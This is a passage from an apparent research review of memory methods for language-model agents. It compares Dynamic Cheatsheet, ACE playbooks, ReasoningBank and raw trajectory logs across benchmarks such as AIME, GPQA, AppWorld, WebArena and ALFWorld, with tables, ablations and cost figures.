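| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2020–24 | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
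| Game of 24 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Equation Balancer | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | 53.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | 75.6 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 75.2 |

The largest headline gains are measured against the minimal prompt, so they include the effect of the longer instructions as well as the effect of memory. On AIME 2020–24, Claude's score rose from 6.7% to 40.6%, an increase of 33.9 points. The longer instructions alone, with an empty cheatsheet, account for 23.4 of those points. Pasting in past cases adds 9.0, and the curator's rewriting adds the last 1.5, which is two questions out of 133.

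GPT-4o shows even less benefit from stored material on the same exam. Its score rose from 9.8% to 24.1% with an empty cheatsheet and stayed within a point of that in the retrieval variant. With the cumulative cheatsheet, it scored 20.3%, lower than with the empty one. Gu and colleagues report 18.0% for the same variant, model and questions.

The results on the single-year exams look better for the cheatsheet, but each exam has only 30 questions. Claude rose from 36.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 by solving four more questions, which could easily be chance. It also solved four more on AIME 2025, bringing its total across the two exams from 18 of 60 to 26 of 60. This is some evidence that the cheatsheet helps, though it comes from one run per exam.

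In an excerpt from Claude's cheatsheet after 20 of the AIME 2024 questions, the entry with the highest count is advice to state the requirements clearly, look for patterns, break the problem into parts and consider edge cases. The next is advice to verify solutions in several ways, including with code. Someone could have put most of this advice in a fixed prompt without any experience of the exam.

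Memory helped Claude more on the science questions. On GPQA Diamond, the longer instructions added half a point, past cases added 3.5 points, and the retrieval cheatsheet added a further 5.1, or ten questions. Claude's cheatsheets for the MMLU-Pro subjects contained short reference guides to physics and engineering principles, which may have helped with related questions. On physics, the score rose from 75.6% with an empty cheatsheet to 82.0%, though verbatim past cases alone raised it to 80.4%.

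Memory raised GPT-4o's GPQA score by at most two questions, and its MMLU-Pro scores fell. In engineering, the cumulative variant scored 9.2 points below the minimal prompt, a loss of 23 questions out of 250, which is more than the slight decline Suzgun and colleagues describe. The longer instructions explain only four of those 23 questions. In physics, the score fell by 5.2 points, but it fell nearly as much with an empty cheatsheet, so the instructions probably caused most of that drop.

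They report only average accuracy on these tests, which leaves gain and regression unknown.

### Full history, repeated answers and cost

Another control put every earlier question and answer into the prompt without any selection. Suzgun and colleagues ran it only on the two short exams:

| Model and exam | Minimal prompt | Empty cheatsheet | Full history | Better cheatsheet variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
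| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o, AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

The fair comparison for the full-history prompt is the empty cheatsheet, since both contained the longer instructions. The full-history prompt did worse in all four cases. Including the full history seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of the instructions. The paper's text gives GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 as 6.7%, but the table gives 13.3%.

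Newer models may handle long records better, at least when the record is about the same problem. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet attempt each problem up to 20 times using its own feedback. On AIME 2025, it scored 60.0% when it could see all its earlier attempts at a problem and 50.0% when a cheatsheet condensed them. On a coding test, the scores were 57.8% and 51.6%. The researchers suggest that the summary dropped intermediate reasoning the model still needed.

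Suzgun and colleagues tested whether the cheatsheet helps only because it uses more computation on each question. They had Claude answer three times and took the most common answer. With the longer instructions, this scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 and 23.3% on AIME 2025, no better than answering once. The cumulative cheatsheet scored 50.0% and 36.7%, so a few more independent tries would not have matched it.

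Dynamic Cheatsheet increased Claude's average token use on AIME 2024, from 494 with an empty cheatsheet to 1,035 in the retrieval variant and 1,831 in the cumulative variant. Suzgun and colleagues argue that reusing solutions saves work over time, which is plausible for a hundred identical puzzles, but the method did not lower the average on this exam. The questions also have to run in sequence, because each depends on the cheatsheet left by the previous ones.

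### Weak curators and lost text

The smaller models benefited less. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved on AIME 2024, from 26.7% with an empty cheatsheet to 36.7% with the cumulative variant, but scored 13.3% with both on AIME 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the retrieval variant raised its score from 41.9% to 49.0%. GPT-4o-mini mostly got worse. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 20.0% with an empty cheatsheet to 13.3% with either variant, and its GPQA Diamond score fell by up to two points. It improved only on AIME 2025, by a single question.

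Suzgun and colleagues give two reasons. A small model solves too few hard problems to fill a cheatsheet with sound methods, and it has trouble finding and applying the right advice in a long document. Giving small models the cheatsheets of larger ones had mixed results, which suggests that better advice alone does not solve the second problem. DeepSeek R1 and o1, early models trained to reason at length before answering, also showed little or inconsistent improvement, because their solutions were too long to condense well.

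Curating is harder for every model without correct answers. When Suzgun and colleagues mapped the GPQA questions by their embeddings, questions answered correctly tended to cluster together, as did those answered incorrectly. A method can therefore help or hurt performance on a whole group of similar questions, depending on whether it is sound. A later section covers this problem, including the cheatsheet's losses on finance tasks when the curator had no correct answers.

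Rewriting can also destroy good advice. To keep an old lesson, the curator has to write it out again in every new cheatsheet. Sometimes it instead wrote a placeholder such as "Previous content [...] preserved", despite the explicit warning in the prompt. Because the new cheatsheet replaces the old one, the lessons it left out were lost. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the placeholders to models being better at reading long texts than at writing them, and they suggest keeping the lessons in an outside database so that the model doesn't have to reproduce them. Repeated rewriting can also make the document shrink abruptly, which *Agentic Context Engineering* calls context collapse. Later sections cover context collapse and how cheatsheets perform over long streams of tasks.

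### Later tests on newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Other researchers have since run Dynamic Cheatsheet on newer models, usually as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results.

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on seven sets of questions and told each memory system whether the answers were right. Even with this feedback, both variants of Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 0.52, compared with 0.54 without memory. The retrieval variant again raised accuracy on GPQA, from 0.55 to 0.62. But on MMLU-Pro Engineering, where Dynamic Cheatsheet had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both variants lowered accuracy from 0.63 to 0.52. On philosophy, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.65 with one variant and 0.60 with the other. A simpler system that retrieved similar past cases, with no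 curator, averaged 0.59.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, ran the retrieval variant on two open models:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, no memory | Qwen3-8B, cheatsheet | MiniMax-M2.7, no memory | MiniMax-M2.7, cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 81.8% | 84.8% | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 68.6% | 68.0% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| APIBench (calling software functions) | 64.5% | 71.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
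| MMLU-Pro Engineering | 50.3% | 51.5% | 60.1% | 63.3% |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | 65.6% | 65.5% | 74.6% | 82.3% |

Both models improved most at calling software functions. The stronger model did worse in programming and mathematics, where it was already strong. Dong and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B the final cheatsheet and tested the model on questions from outside the sequence. It scored one point higher than it did without memory in engineering, the same in programming and lower on the other three tests. This suggests that the final document contained little general advice, and that much of the benefit within the sequence came from retrieving similar cases. Qwen3-8B also used about 36 times as many tokens with the cheatsheet as it did without memory. When the curator failed to produce a usable cheatsheet, the system used the retrieved cases instead, which made some of the documents very long.

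*MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) reports the sharpest contrast. On AIME 2024, the cheatsheet raised GPT-4.1 from 40.7% to 52.0% and GPT-4.1-mini from 48.7% to 62.3%, but it lowered GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that reasons at length, from 86.7% to 39.3%. Three other memory methods also lowered that model's score, though by less. The baseline prompt simply asked the model to think step by step, so some of the GPT-4.1 models' gains may come from the cheatsheet method's longer instructions. GPT-OSS-20B's drop is harder to explain, but perhaps the instructions and stored advice disrupted an approach that already worked well.

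Dynamic Cheatsheet has shown less benefit with the stronger reasoning models of 2025. Across six tests and a group of models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Tu and colleagues found an average of 62.7% with the cheatsheet and 66.8% without it. Each side of this comparison had an advantage, since the curator had the correct answers and the score without memory is the best of 20 successive attempts. A closer match may be the same models set to high reasoning effort, which averaged 62.1%, about the same as with the cheatsheet. Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on recognising sensitive information and got 87.0% both without memory and with the retrieval variant, and 84.0% with the cumulative variant.

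Strong models now have little to learn from the original tests. Without memory, GPT-OSS-20B solves 26 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions on average, and 28 when it takes the most common of several answers. By comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 15 with its best cheatsheet. In the Game of 24, a model that writes the program on its first puzzle also has nothing left to learn from the other 99.

Researchers still use cheatsheets but are moving away from the single document. Gu and colleagues store each lesson as a separate database record, so changing one doesn't affect the others. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (October 2026) describes a cheatsheet that groups short lessons into clusters by their embeddings and creates a new cluster when a lesson is unlike any existing one.

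## Playbooks and strategy banks: storing lessons as separate items

A model that rewrites its whole cheatsheet after every task can lose almost all of it in one step, a failure called context collapse. *Agentic Context Engineering* describes a run on AppWorld in which Dynamic Cheatsheet had built up 18,282 tokens of advice by step 60, with an accuracy of 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the document as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent scored with no cheatsheet.

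On AppWorld's normal test set of 168 tasks, those percentages would correspond to 112 solved tasks before the collapse, 96 after it and 107 without a cheatsheet. The agent therefore solved about five more tasks with the 18,000 tokens of advice than without a cheatsheet, but 16 fewer after the collapse than before it. A nearly empty cheatsheet should have left the agent with about the same score as having none. The surviving text may have been misleading, or some of the drop may have been chance. The paper presents this as a single case and does not report how often collapse happens.

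Brevity bias is slower than collapse and, unlike collapse, may not show up immediately in the document's length. Methods that repeatedly revise a prompt tend to favour short, general instructions, so specific advice can gradually disappear. The paper cites work by Gao and colleagues on prompts for writing software tests, where repeated revision kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". In AppWorld, a lesson that a certain function returns a list of ID numbers instead of full records might become a reminder to check the format of results. The reminder is correct, but the agent has to rediscover what the function returns.

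Two systems released in autumn 2025, ACE and ReasoningBank, store each lesson separately so that no model has to rewrite the whole collection.

### How ACE updates a playbook

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) came out in October 2025 and appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its playbook is a list of lessons under headings such as strategies and hard rules. Each lesson has an identifier and two counters, which record how often a model has tagged it as helpful or harmful. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show a lesson from a playbook they built with ACE, which is to take identifiers, such as an artist's ID, from earlier results instead of assuming them. The lesson had been tagged as helpful 166 times and never as harmful.

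One model plays three roles, with a different prompt for each:

1. The generator attempts the task with the whole playbook in its prompt.
2. The reflector reads the attempt and any feedback, such as error messages, test results or a reference solution. It works out what went wrong and what to remember, and tags existing lessons as helpful, harmful or neutral. It can refine this analysis over several rounds, up to five in the main tests.
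3. The curator compares the reflection with the playbook and writes only the lessons that are missing.

Ordinary code does the rest. It gives each new lesson an identifier, appends it to the list and updates the counters. It also compares the embeddings of lessons and merges near-duplicates. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes a system built on ACE, writes the update as

Pₜ₊₁ = Apply(Pₜ, Δₜ)

where P is the playbook and Δ is the set of edits from the latest task. Unlike in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model produces only Δ, and a program applies it, so old lessons stay word for word unless the program merges or deletes them. This prevents the kind of collapse seen in the AppWorld run. It offers less protection against brevity bias, since the curator can still write a vague lesson in the first place.

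Suppose the agent has to count a user's playlists, which a music app returns one page at a time. The agent follows lesson 3 in the playbook below, stops after ten pages and reports too few playlists. The playbook is invented, but the mistake comes from an example in ACE's prompts.

| Lesson | Helpful / harmful before | Helpful / harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log in to an app before calling its other functions. | 6 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
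| 2. Read a function's specification before using it. | 4 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| 3. When results come in pages, read the first ten. | 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| 4. Identify roommates from the phone contacts, not from payment descriptions. | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| 5. When splitting a bill, count the user as well. | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 6. When results come in pages, keep going until a page is empty. | not yet written | 0 / 0 |

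The reflector tagged the first two lessons as helpful and the third as harmful, and the curator wrote the sixth, so the model had to write only one new sentence and a few tags. In one AppWorld run, the curator read about 28,700 tokens per call and wrote about 305.

But lesson 3 is still in the playbook, where it contradicts lesson 6. The published curator prompt only lets the curator add lessons. *Agentic Context Engineering* also describes pruning old entries and filtering out those tagged as harmful, but when Pham and colleagues ran ACE's batched mode, the only step that removed lessons was merging near-duplicates. Their agent saw the lessons without the counters, so it would have had no sign that lesson 3 had failed.

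### ACE's results on AppWorld

The main AppWorld tests used DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, for all three roles. The average in the last column gives equal weight to the four scores:

| Method | Normal tasks | Normal scenarios | Challenge tasks | Challenge scenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.7% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 21.6% | 42.4% |
| Demonstrations | 64.3% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
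| GEPA, offline | 64.9% | 44.6% | 46.0% | 30.2% | 46.4% |
| ACE, offline | 76.2% | 64.3% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
| ACE, offline, no reference solutions | 75.0% | 64.3% | 54.4% | 35.2% | 57.2% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | 65.5% | 58.9% | 52.3% | 30.8% | 51.9% |
| ACE, online | 67.9% | 51.8% | 61.4% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| ACE, online after offline warm-up | 69.6% | 53.6% | 66.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% |

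GEPA optimises a prompt by generating new versions and keeping those that score well. The demonstrations are as many training examples as fit in the context window, with no retrieval to select relevant ones. They raised the average by 3.6 points, while a playbook built offline from the training tasks raised it by 17.0. Most of ACE's improvement remained when the reflector had no reference solutions and relied on signals such as whether the code ran. A later section covers tasks where such feedback is missing or unreliable.

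In the online comparison, ACE leads Dynamic Cheatsheet by 4.2 points, 56.1% to 51.9%, when it starts without a playbook built offline. The paper's main table lists ACE at 59.5%, a lead of 7.6 points, but its ablation table, which tests parts of the method separately, shows that this score comes from a run that began with such a playbook. ACE's lead comes entirely from the challenge set. On the normal set, Dynamic Cheatsheet completed 33 of the 56 scenarios, while ACE completed 29 without the offline playbook and 30 with it.

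Continuing to add lessons may even have lowered performance on the normal set. Without reference solutions, the agent with a fixed offline playbook solved 75.0% of normal tasks, while the agent that kept updating its offline playbook solved 69.6%, or nine fewer tasks. This is only suggestive, because the two offline playbooks may not have been identical. On the challenge set, which has more than twice as many tasks to learn from, the agent that kept learning did much better than the one with the fixed playbook.

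ACE also helped other models. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ACE raised the online average by less, from 34.6% to 42.2%, while Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered it to 33.1%. With GPT-5.1, on the normal set only, ACE raised the average of the task and scenario scores from 54.2% to 65.8%, and Dynamic Cheatsheet raised it to 58.9%. ACE's 11.6-point gain with GPT-5.1 is larger than its online gain with DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same set, which was 8.3 points even with the warm-up.

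### Which parts of ACE matter, and what they cost

The most informative ablation turned off ACE's small additions but kept its other parts. On the normal test set, the offline average fell from 70.3% to 56.9%, only 3.6 points above the score without adaptation. Storing lessons separately therefore seems to account for most of ACE's benefit. The other parts contributed less. Across both test sets, the full method averaged 59.4%. Limiting it to a single pass over the training tasks lowered the average to 56.8%, and also removing the reflector lowered it to 55.1%.

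These scores come without margins of error, and ACE's results seem to vary considerably from run to run. The nominal setting of five reflection rounds gives 70.3% in one table and 67.6% in another. Pham and colleagues found much larger swings when they used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to build three playbooks from the same AppWorld tasks in different orders. The agent scored 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0% with the three playbooks, and 78.4% without one. If results with DeepSeek-V3.1 vary even roughly as much, a difference of two or three points between versions of ACE means little. The 13-point drop without small additions is more convincing, but it would be good to see it repeated.

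ACE takes less time and money to update than methods that rewrite everything. Building the AppWorld playbook took 9,517 seconds with ACE, compared with 53,898 for GEPA. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports, updating online took 5,503 seconds and $2.90 with ACE, and 65,104 seconds and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

Using the playbook is more expensive. The agent read about 366,000 input tokens per AppWorld task, compared with 172,000 without it. The playbook stays the same from step to step, so a provider can cache the computation for that part of the prompt and charge less to reuse it. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of ACE's input came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6% compared with running ACE at full price. But an agent without a playbook would get a discount too, because it also repeats much of its prompt at every step.

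### Do the counters find the good lessons?

Pham and colleagues tested three open models on AppWorld, WebShop and ALFWorld, and found that the helpful and harmful counters are a poor guide to which items to keep when pruning a playbook.

Their clearest example is a rule from an AppWorld playbook that told the agent always to give a non-empty answer when it closed a task. But many AppWorld tasks ask the agent to do something and expect no answer. With this and similar rules in the prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without the rules. The reflector had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. In that run, the reflector's only feedback was whether each task passed. When its feedback included which tests failed, it wrote no such rule.

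The reflector reviews only attempts made with a lesson in the prompt, so it can't compare them with attempts made without it. A rule about closing tasks also applies to every attempt, so it has many chances to be tagged. Across 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between helpful tags and the measured effect on success was only 0.21, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

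Pham and colleagues instead measure the effect directly. They sort a playbook's lessons into eight blocks by topic, then run the agent on practice tasks, including or leaving out each block at random with probability ½. The effect of block j is

θⱼ = E[y | zⱼ = 1] − E[y | zⱼ = 0]

where y is the success score, and zⱼ is 1 when the prompt includes the block and 0 when it does not. If the agent solves 60% of practice tasks with a block and 70% without it, the block's effect is −10 points, and the method drops it. They use blocks because the effect of a single lesson is usually too small to detect in a few hundred runs.

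The table shows average scores over eleven combinations of model, benchmark and type of feedback:

| What the agent reads | Average score |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 |
| Whole ACE playbook | 51.2 |
| Lessons with the best counters | 50.9 |
| Lessons chosen at random | 50.9 |
| Blocks with a measured benefit | 61.9 |
| Best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.1 |
| Best of the whole and pruned playbooks, or none | 67.2 |

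In the rows with lesson selection, the agent gets at most 40% of the playbook's tokens, and in the last two rows, the best option is chosen using practice tasks. Pruning by counters did no better than pruning at random. Most of the improvement came from growing several playbooks and testing them before use, and measuring blocks as well added only 1.1 points. Measuring blocks helped more when the playbooks had grown longer. In one such AppWorld setting, the agent averaged 46.6 with whole playbooks, 78.4 with no playbook, and 84.9 with a selection of measured blocks.

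The effect of whole playbooks also varies widely around the average. They raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 74.9 to 89.7 on ALFWorld but lowered it from 78.4 to 19.2 on AppWorld when the reflector's only feedback was whether each task had passed. Because the effect is so unpredictable, testing a playbook before use matters more than how it stores lessons. Storing lessons separately makes testing more useful, because a designer can remove the harmful ones. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, where entries depend more on one another, pruning single documents by measured effect gave an average of 61.1, no better than the 61.3 for leaving them whole.

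### ReasoningBank: lessons from successes and failures

ReasoningBank, released in September 2025, also appeared at ICLR 2026. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, give each lesson three parts: a title, a one-sentence description and the content, which is a few sentences of advice. In one of their examples, an agent without memory had to find the date of a user's first purchase on a shopping site. It looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. An item that would prevent this mistake might read as follows (the wording is invented):

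- **Title:** Check the complete record
- **Description:** A summary page may leave out older entries.
- **Content:** When a question asks for the first, last or total of something, find the page with the full history. Go through every page of it before answering.

After each task, the model that ran the agent judges whether the attempt succeeded, using the request, the actions, the final state of the page and the agent's reply. It has no correct answer to check against. A second prompt then has the model explain why the attempt worked or, if it judged the attempt a failure, what went wrong and how to prevent it. The model writes at most three items, which should not mention particular websites or requests. The software adds them to the store, along with the request and the original trajectory, and never merges or deletes anything.

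For a new task, the software compares the embedding of the request with those of past requests. By default, it puts the titles and contents of the items from the single most similar past task into the system prompt, so the agent usually sees no more than three lessons. The agent has to state at each step whether it will use each one. Because the search compares tasks and not lessons, it can miss a widely applicable lesson that came from a different kind of task, whereas ACE would show that lesson every time.

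ReasoningBank differs from earlier memories of workflows and successful trajectories mainly because it also stores lessons from failures. In a shorter account of the system, *ReasoningBank*, Yan and Lee (2026) contrast a simple rule to click a "Load More" button with a lesson from a failed attempt to first check which page is open, so the agent avoids getting stuck in endless scrolling.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the system online on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site. They compared it with their own versions of Synapse, which stores successful trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores successful routines. All three retrieved and appended entries in the same way, so differences in their results mostly reflect what each one stores.

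| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Synapse | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank also shortened the attempts, from 9.7 to 8.3 steps on average with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate comparison, it used 4.3% more tokens per task than the agent without memory, including the tokens for judging attempts and writing lessons, while Synapse used 15% more.

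ReasoningBank also improved results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 38.8% with ReasoningBank and 34.2% without memory, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 57.4% with it and 54.0% without. There is much less evidence that the lessons transfer to tasks spanning several websites. On WebArena's 29 multi-site tasks, ReasoningBank solved only one or two more than the no-memory baseline with each model, though Ouyang and colleagues describe the gain as notable.

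Lessons from failures account for less of the benefit than lessons from successes. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well, a further gain of six tasks. Adding failures raised Synapse's score by about one point and lowered Agent Workflow Memory's by about two, so failed attempts seem to be more useful once a model has worked out what to avoid.

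The model's judgments of success were 72.7% accurate on these tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%, the success rate hardly changed, and it was highest with a perfect judge.

### Several attempts at each task

Ouyang and colleagues also combined ReasoningBank with repeated attempts, a method they call memory-aware test-time scaling, or MaTTS. In the parallel version, the agent attempts the same task several times. A model then compares the attempts and writes up to five lessons about what separated the good ones from the bad. In the sequential version, the agent rechecks and revises a single attempt, and its notes from each check also go into the lessons.

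The success rate on shopping tasks rose from 49.7% to 55.1% when the agent made five parallel attempts at each task and a model chose the best one. It reached only 52.4% when the model drew lessons from each attempt separately, which suggests that comparing attempts helps. Five rounds of sequential revision gave 54.5%. Without memory, five parallel attempts raised the success rate only from 39.0% to 42.2%, so extra attempts alone do not explain the result.

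Some of that increase comes from choosing the best attempt rather than from better lessons. When Ouyang and colleagues instead picked one of the five attempts at random, the success rate was 53.0%. The improved memory therefore added about 3.3 points, or six tasks, and choosing among attempts added another 2.1. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 62.1% of tasks, so the model often failed to pick a successful one. Across all WebArena tasks, the method raised ReasoningBank's single-attempt scores by 2.4 to 3.0 points for the three models. The agent has to do each task five times to get this benefit, which may be worthwhile while building a memory but would take a lot of compute to keep up.

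### The whole playbook or a few retrieved lessons

The ACE and ReasoningBank papers differ on how much advice a model can use. *Agentic Context Engineering* argues that models, unlike people, work better with long, detailed material and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. It allows for exceptions such as HotpotQA, where a few general instructions may be enough, and the Game of 24, where one reusable rule is enough. In the ReasoningBank paper, Ouyang and colleagues found that the agent did worse when given lessons from more past tasks. It solved 49.7% of the shopping tasks with lessons from one past task, 46.0% with lessons from two and 44.4% with lessons from four, which was still better than with no memory.

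Pham and colleagues tried both approaches on the same ACE playbooks, giving the agent either all the lessons or those most similar to the task, up to 40% of the tokens. The averages were close, at 51.2 for the whole playbook and 50.0 for retrieval, but individual results differed widely. On WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.4 without a playbook, 60.3 with all of it and 45.3 with the retrieved part. On AppWorld with pass-or-fail feedback, the whole playbook sharply lowered the score, to 19.2, and retrieval reduced the harm, with a score of 35.2. Similarity to the task is therefore a poor guide to whether a lesson is good, and retrieving fewer lessons can remove a playbook's benefit as easily as its harm.

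Retrieval has a clearer advantage when one memory serves many kinds of work. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, ran ACE and ReasoningBank with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, using 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. These covered AppWorld, function calling, web research, expert questions, software repair and customer support. Neither system received correct answers. The changes from the no-memory baseline, in percentage points and averaged over the three models, were:

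| Arrangement of tasks | ACE | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| A separate memory for each benchmark | +2.28 | +0.78 |
| One memory, benchmarks in turn | +2.26 | +0.46 |
| One memory, all tasks shuffled together | −1.26 | +1.79 |

Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to retrieval, which keeps lessons about unrelated work out of the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but about five-sixths of ACE's decline between the first and last arrangements came from two benchmarks, function calling and customer support. Customer support scores varied widely between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

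These gains are also much smaller than those in the original papers. With a separate memory for AppWorld, ACE raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 41.2% to 47.5% but lowered GPT-5.4's from 44.6% to 39.1%. In the original online test on the challenge set, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 41.5% to 61.4% without a warm-up. The gains may be smaller partly because the agents had only 50 tasks to learn from, compared with 417 in the original test.

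Some newer designs keep several playbooks and choose among them. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a system with separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for broader families and for general use. The system sends each new task to a suitable group or starts a new one. A lesson should reach the general playbook only after it has proved useful in several groups. With separate playbooks, the agent can read all the detailed advice for one kind of work without reading the advice for every other kind.

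## What trajectories and distilled lessons each keep and lose

In the kitchen example, the agent washed the apple only after putting it in the fridge once. The lesson from that attempt was "If the request asks for a clean, hot or cool object, wash, heat or cool it before taking it to its destination." The trajectory and the lesson keep different things:

| | Trajectory | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Exact commands | All ten, in wording the simulation accepts | None |
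| Order | The whole sequence, including the detour | Wash, heat or cool before delivering |
| Conditions of use | Not stated, so the agent has to compare the old request with the new one | Any request for a clean, hot or cool object |
| Evidence of the outcome | No completion message after the first placement, one after the second | None |
| Length | Ten commands with their results | 22 words |
| Reach | Tasks that closely match this one | Three kinds of chore |

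The lesson covers heating and cooling, but the agent did neither in this attempt, so the curator must have added those cases from general knowledge. The curator was right here, but an agent reading the lesson can't tell which part came from experience. The trajectory contains only what happened, including three unnecessary commands, and an agent that copies it exactly will put the apple in the fridge twice.

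How much detail a lesson loses also depends on the curator's instructions. ReasoningBank's curator is instructed not to mention particular websites or requests. Shen and colleagues instead require a workflow for shopping tasks that lists each action and summarises what the agent saw after it. For software repair, they ask for file paths, search patterns and test commands. Lessons of this kind are closer to edited trajectories than to general advice.

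### The credit problem

Most attempts end with a single result for the whole sequence, which creates the credit problem of working out which action mattered. The agent with the apple issued ten commands and succeeded. That success supports equally well the lessons that it should wash the apple before delivering it, that it should look on the countertops first, and that it should put an object in the fridge once before washing it.

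A curator that recommends action *a* is making a claim about a difference:

effect of *a* = P(success | *a*) − P(success | not *a*)

A single attempt shows the outcome of what the agent did, but not of what it could have done instead. The curator has to fill in the rest from its own understanding of the task, so every lesson contains a guess about causes. For a failed attempt, the curator has to guess both which step caused the failure and which untried alternative would have worked. Zhang and colleagues list "phantom strategies" from failed attempts among the faulty entries they found in their puzzle memories.

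Feedback during the attempt helps the curator tell which steps mattered. The agent saw no completion message after it put the unwashed apple in the fridge, which is good evidence that washing mattered. Several attempts at the same task also help, as they did with ReasoningBank, because the curator can look for what the successful ones had in common. But attempts usually differ in many places, so the curator still has to do some guessing. Pham and colleagues include lessons at random to measure whether a block of lessons helps, but they can only do this after a curator has written the block.

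Storing the trajectory does not solve the credit problem either, because the agent that reads it still has to work out which steps to copy. But the agent makes that judgment knowing the new task, and a wrong judgment affects only that task as long as the record stays unchanged. When a curator turns its guess into a rule, later agents see the rule without the evidence they would need to question it.

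### Logs of past attempts against three distilled memories

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing logs of past attempts with memories built by ACE, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet. On AppWorld, the experience consisted of attempts at 140 tasks, 86 of them successful, and the agents then tried 100 other tasks. The ALFWorld test had 48 tasks. In both, the agent had the whole memory in its prompt, with no retrieval. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

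| Test and model | No memory | All logs | Best log version | ACE with ground truth | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 73 | 76 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-mini | 14 | 23 | 23 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 8 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 64 | 57 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 70 | 60 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
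| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 92 | 85 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 81 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 92 | 83 | 73 | 81 | 81 |

The score for the best log version is the highest of six, which come from using all the logs, samples of 64, 32 and 16 logs, and two selections made by a model. This gives the logs an advantage because one of the six may do well by chance, so the column for all logs is a fairer comparison.

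On ALFWorld, every model scored higher with the full set of logs than with any distilled memory, usually by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues repeated this test four times with two of the models. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 91.1% with the logs, 75.3% with ACE, 69.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. The error margins were one to six points, so this order is unlikely to be due to chance.

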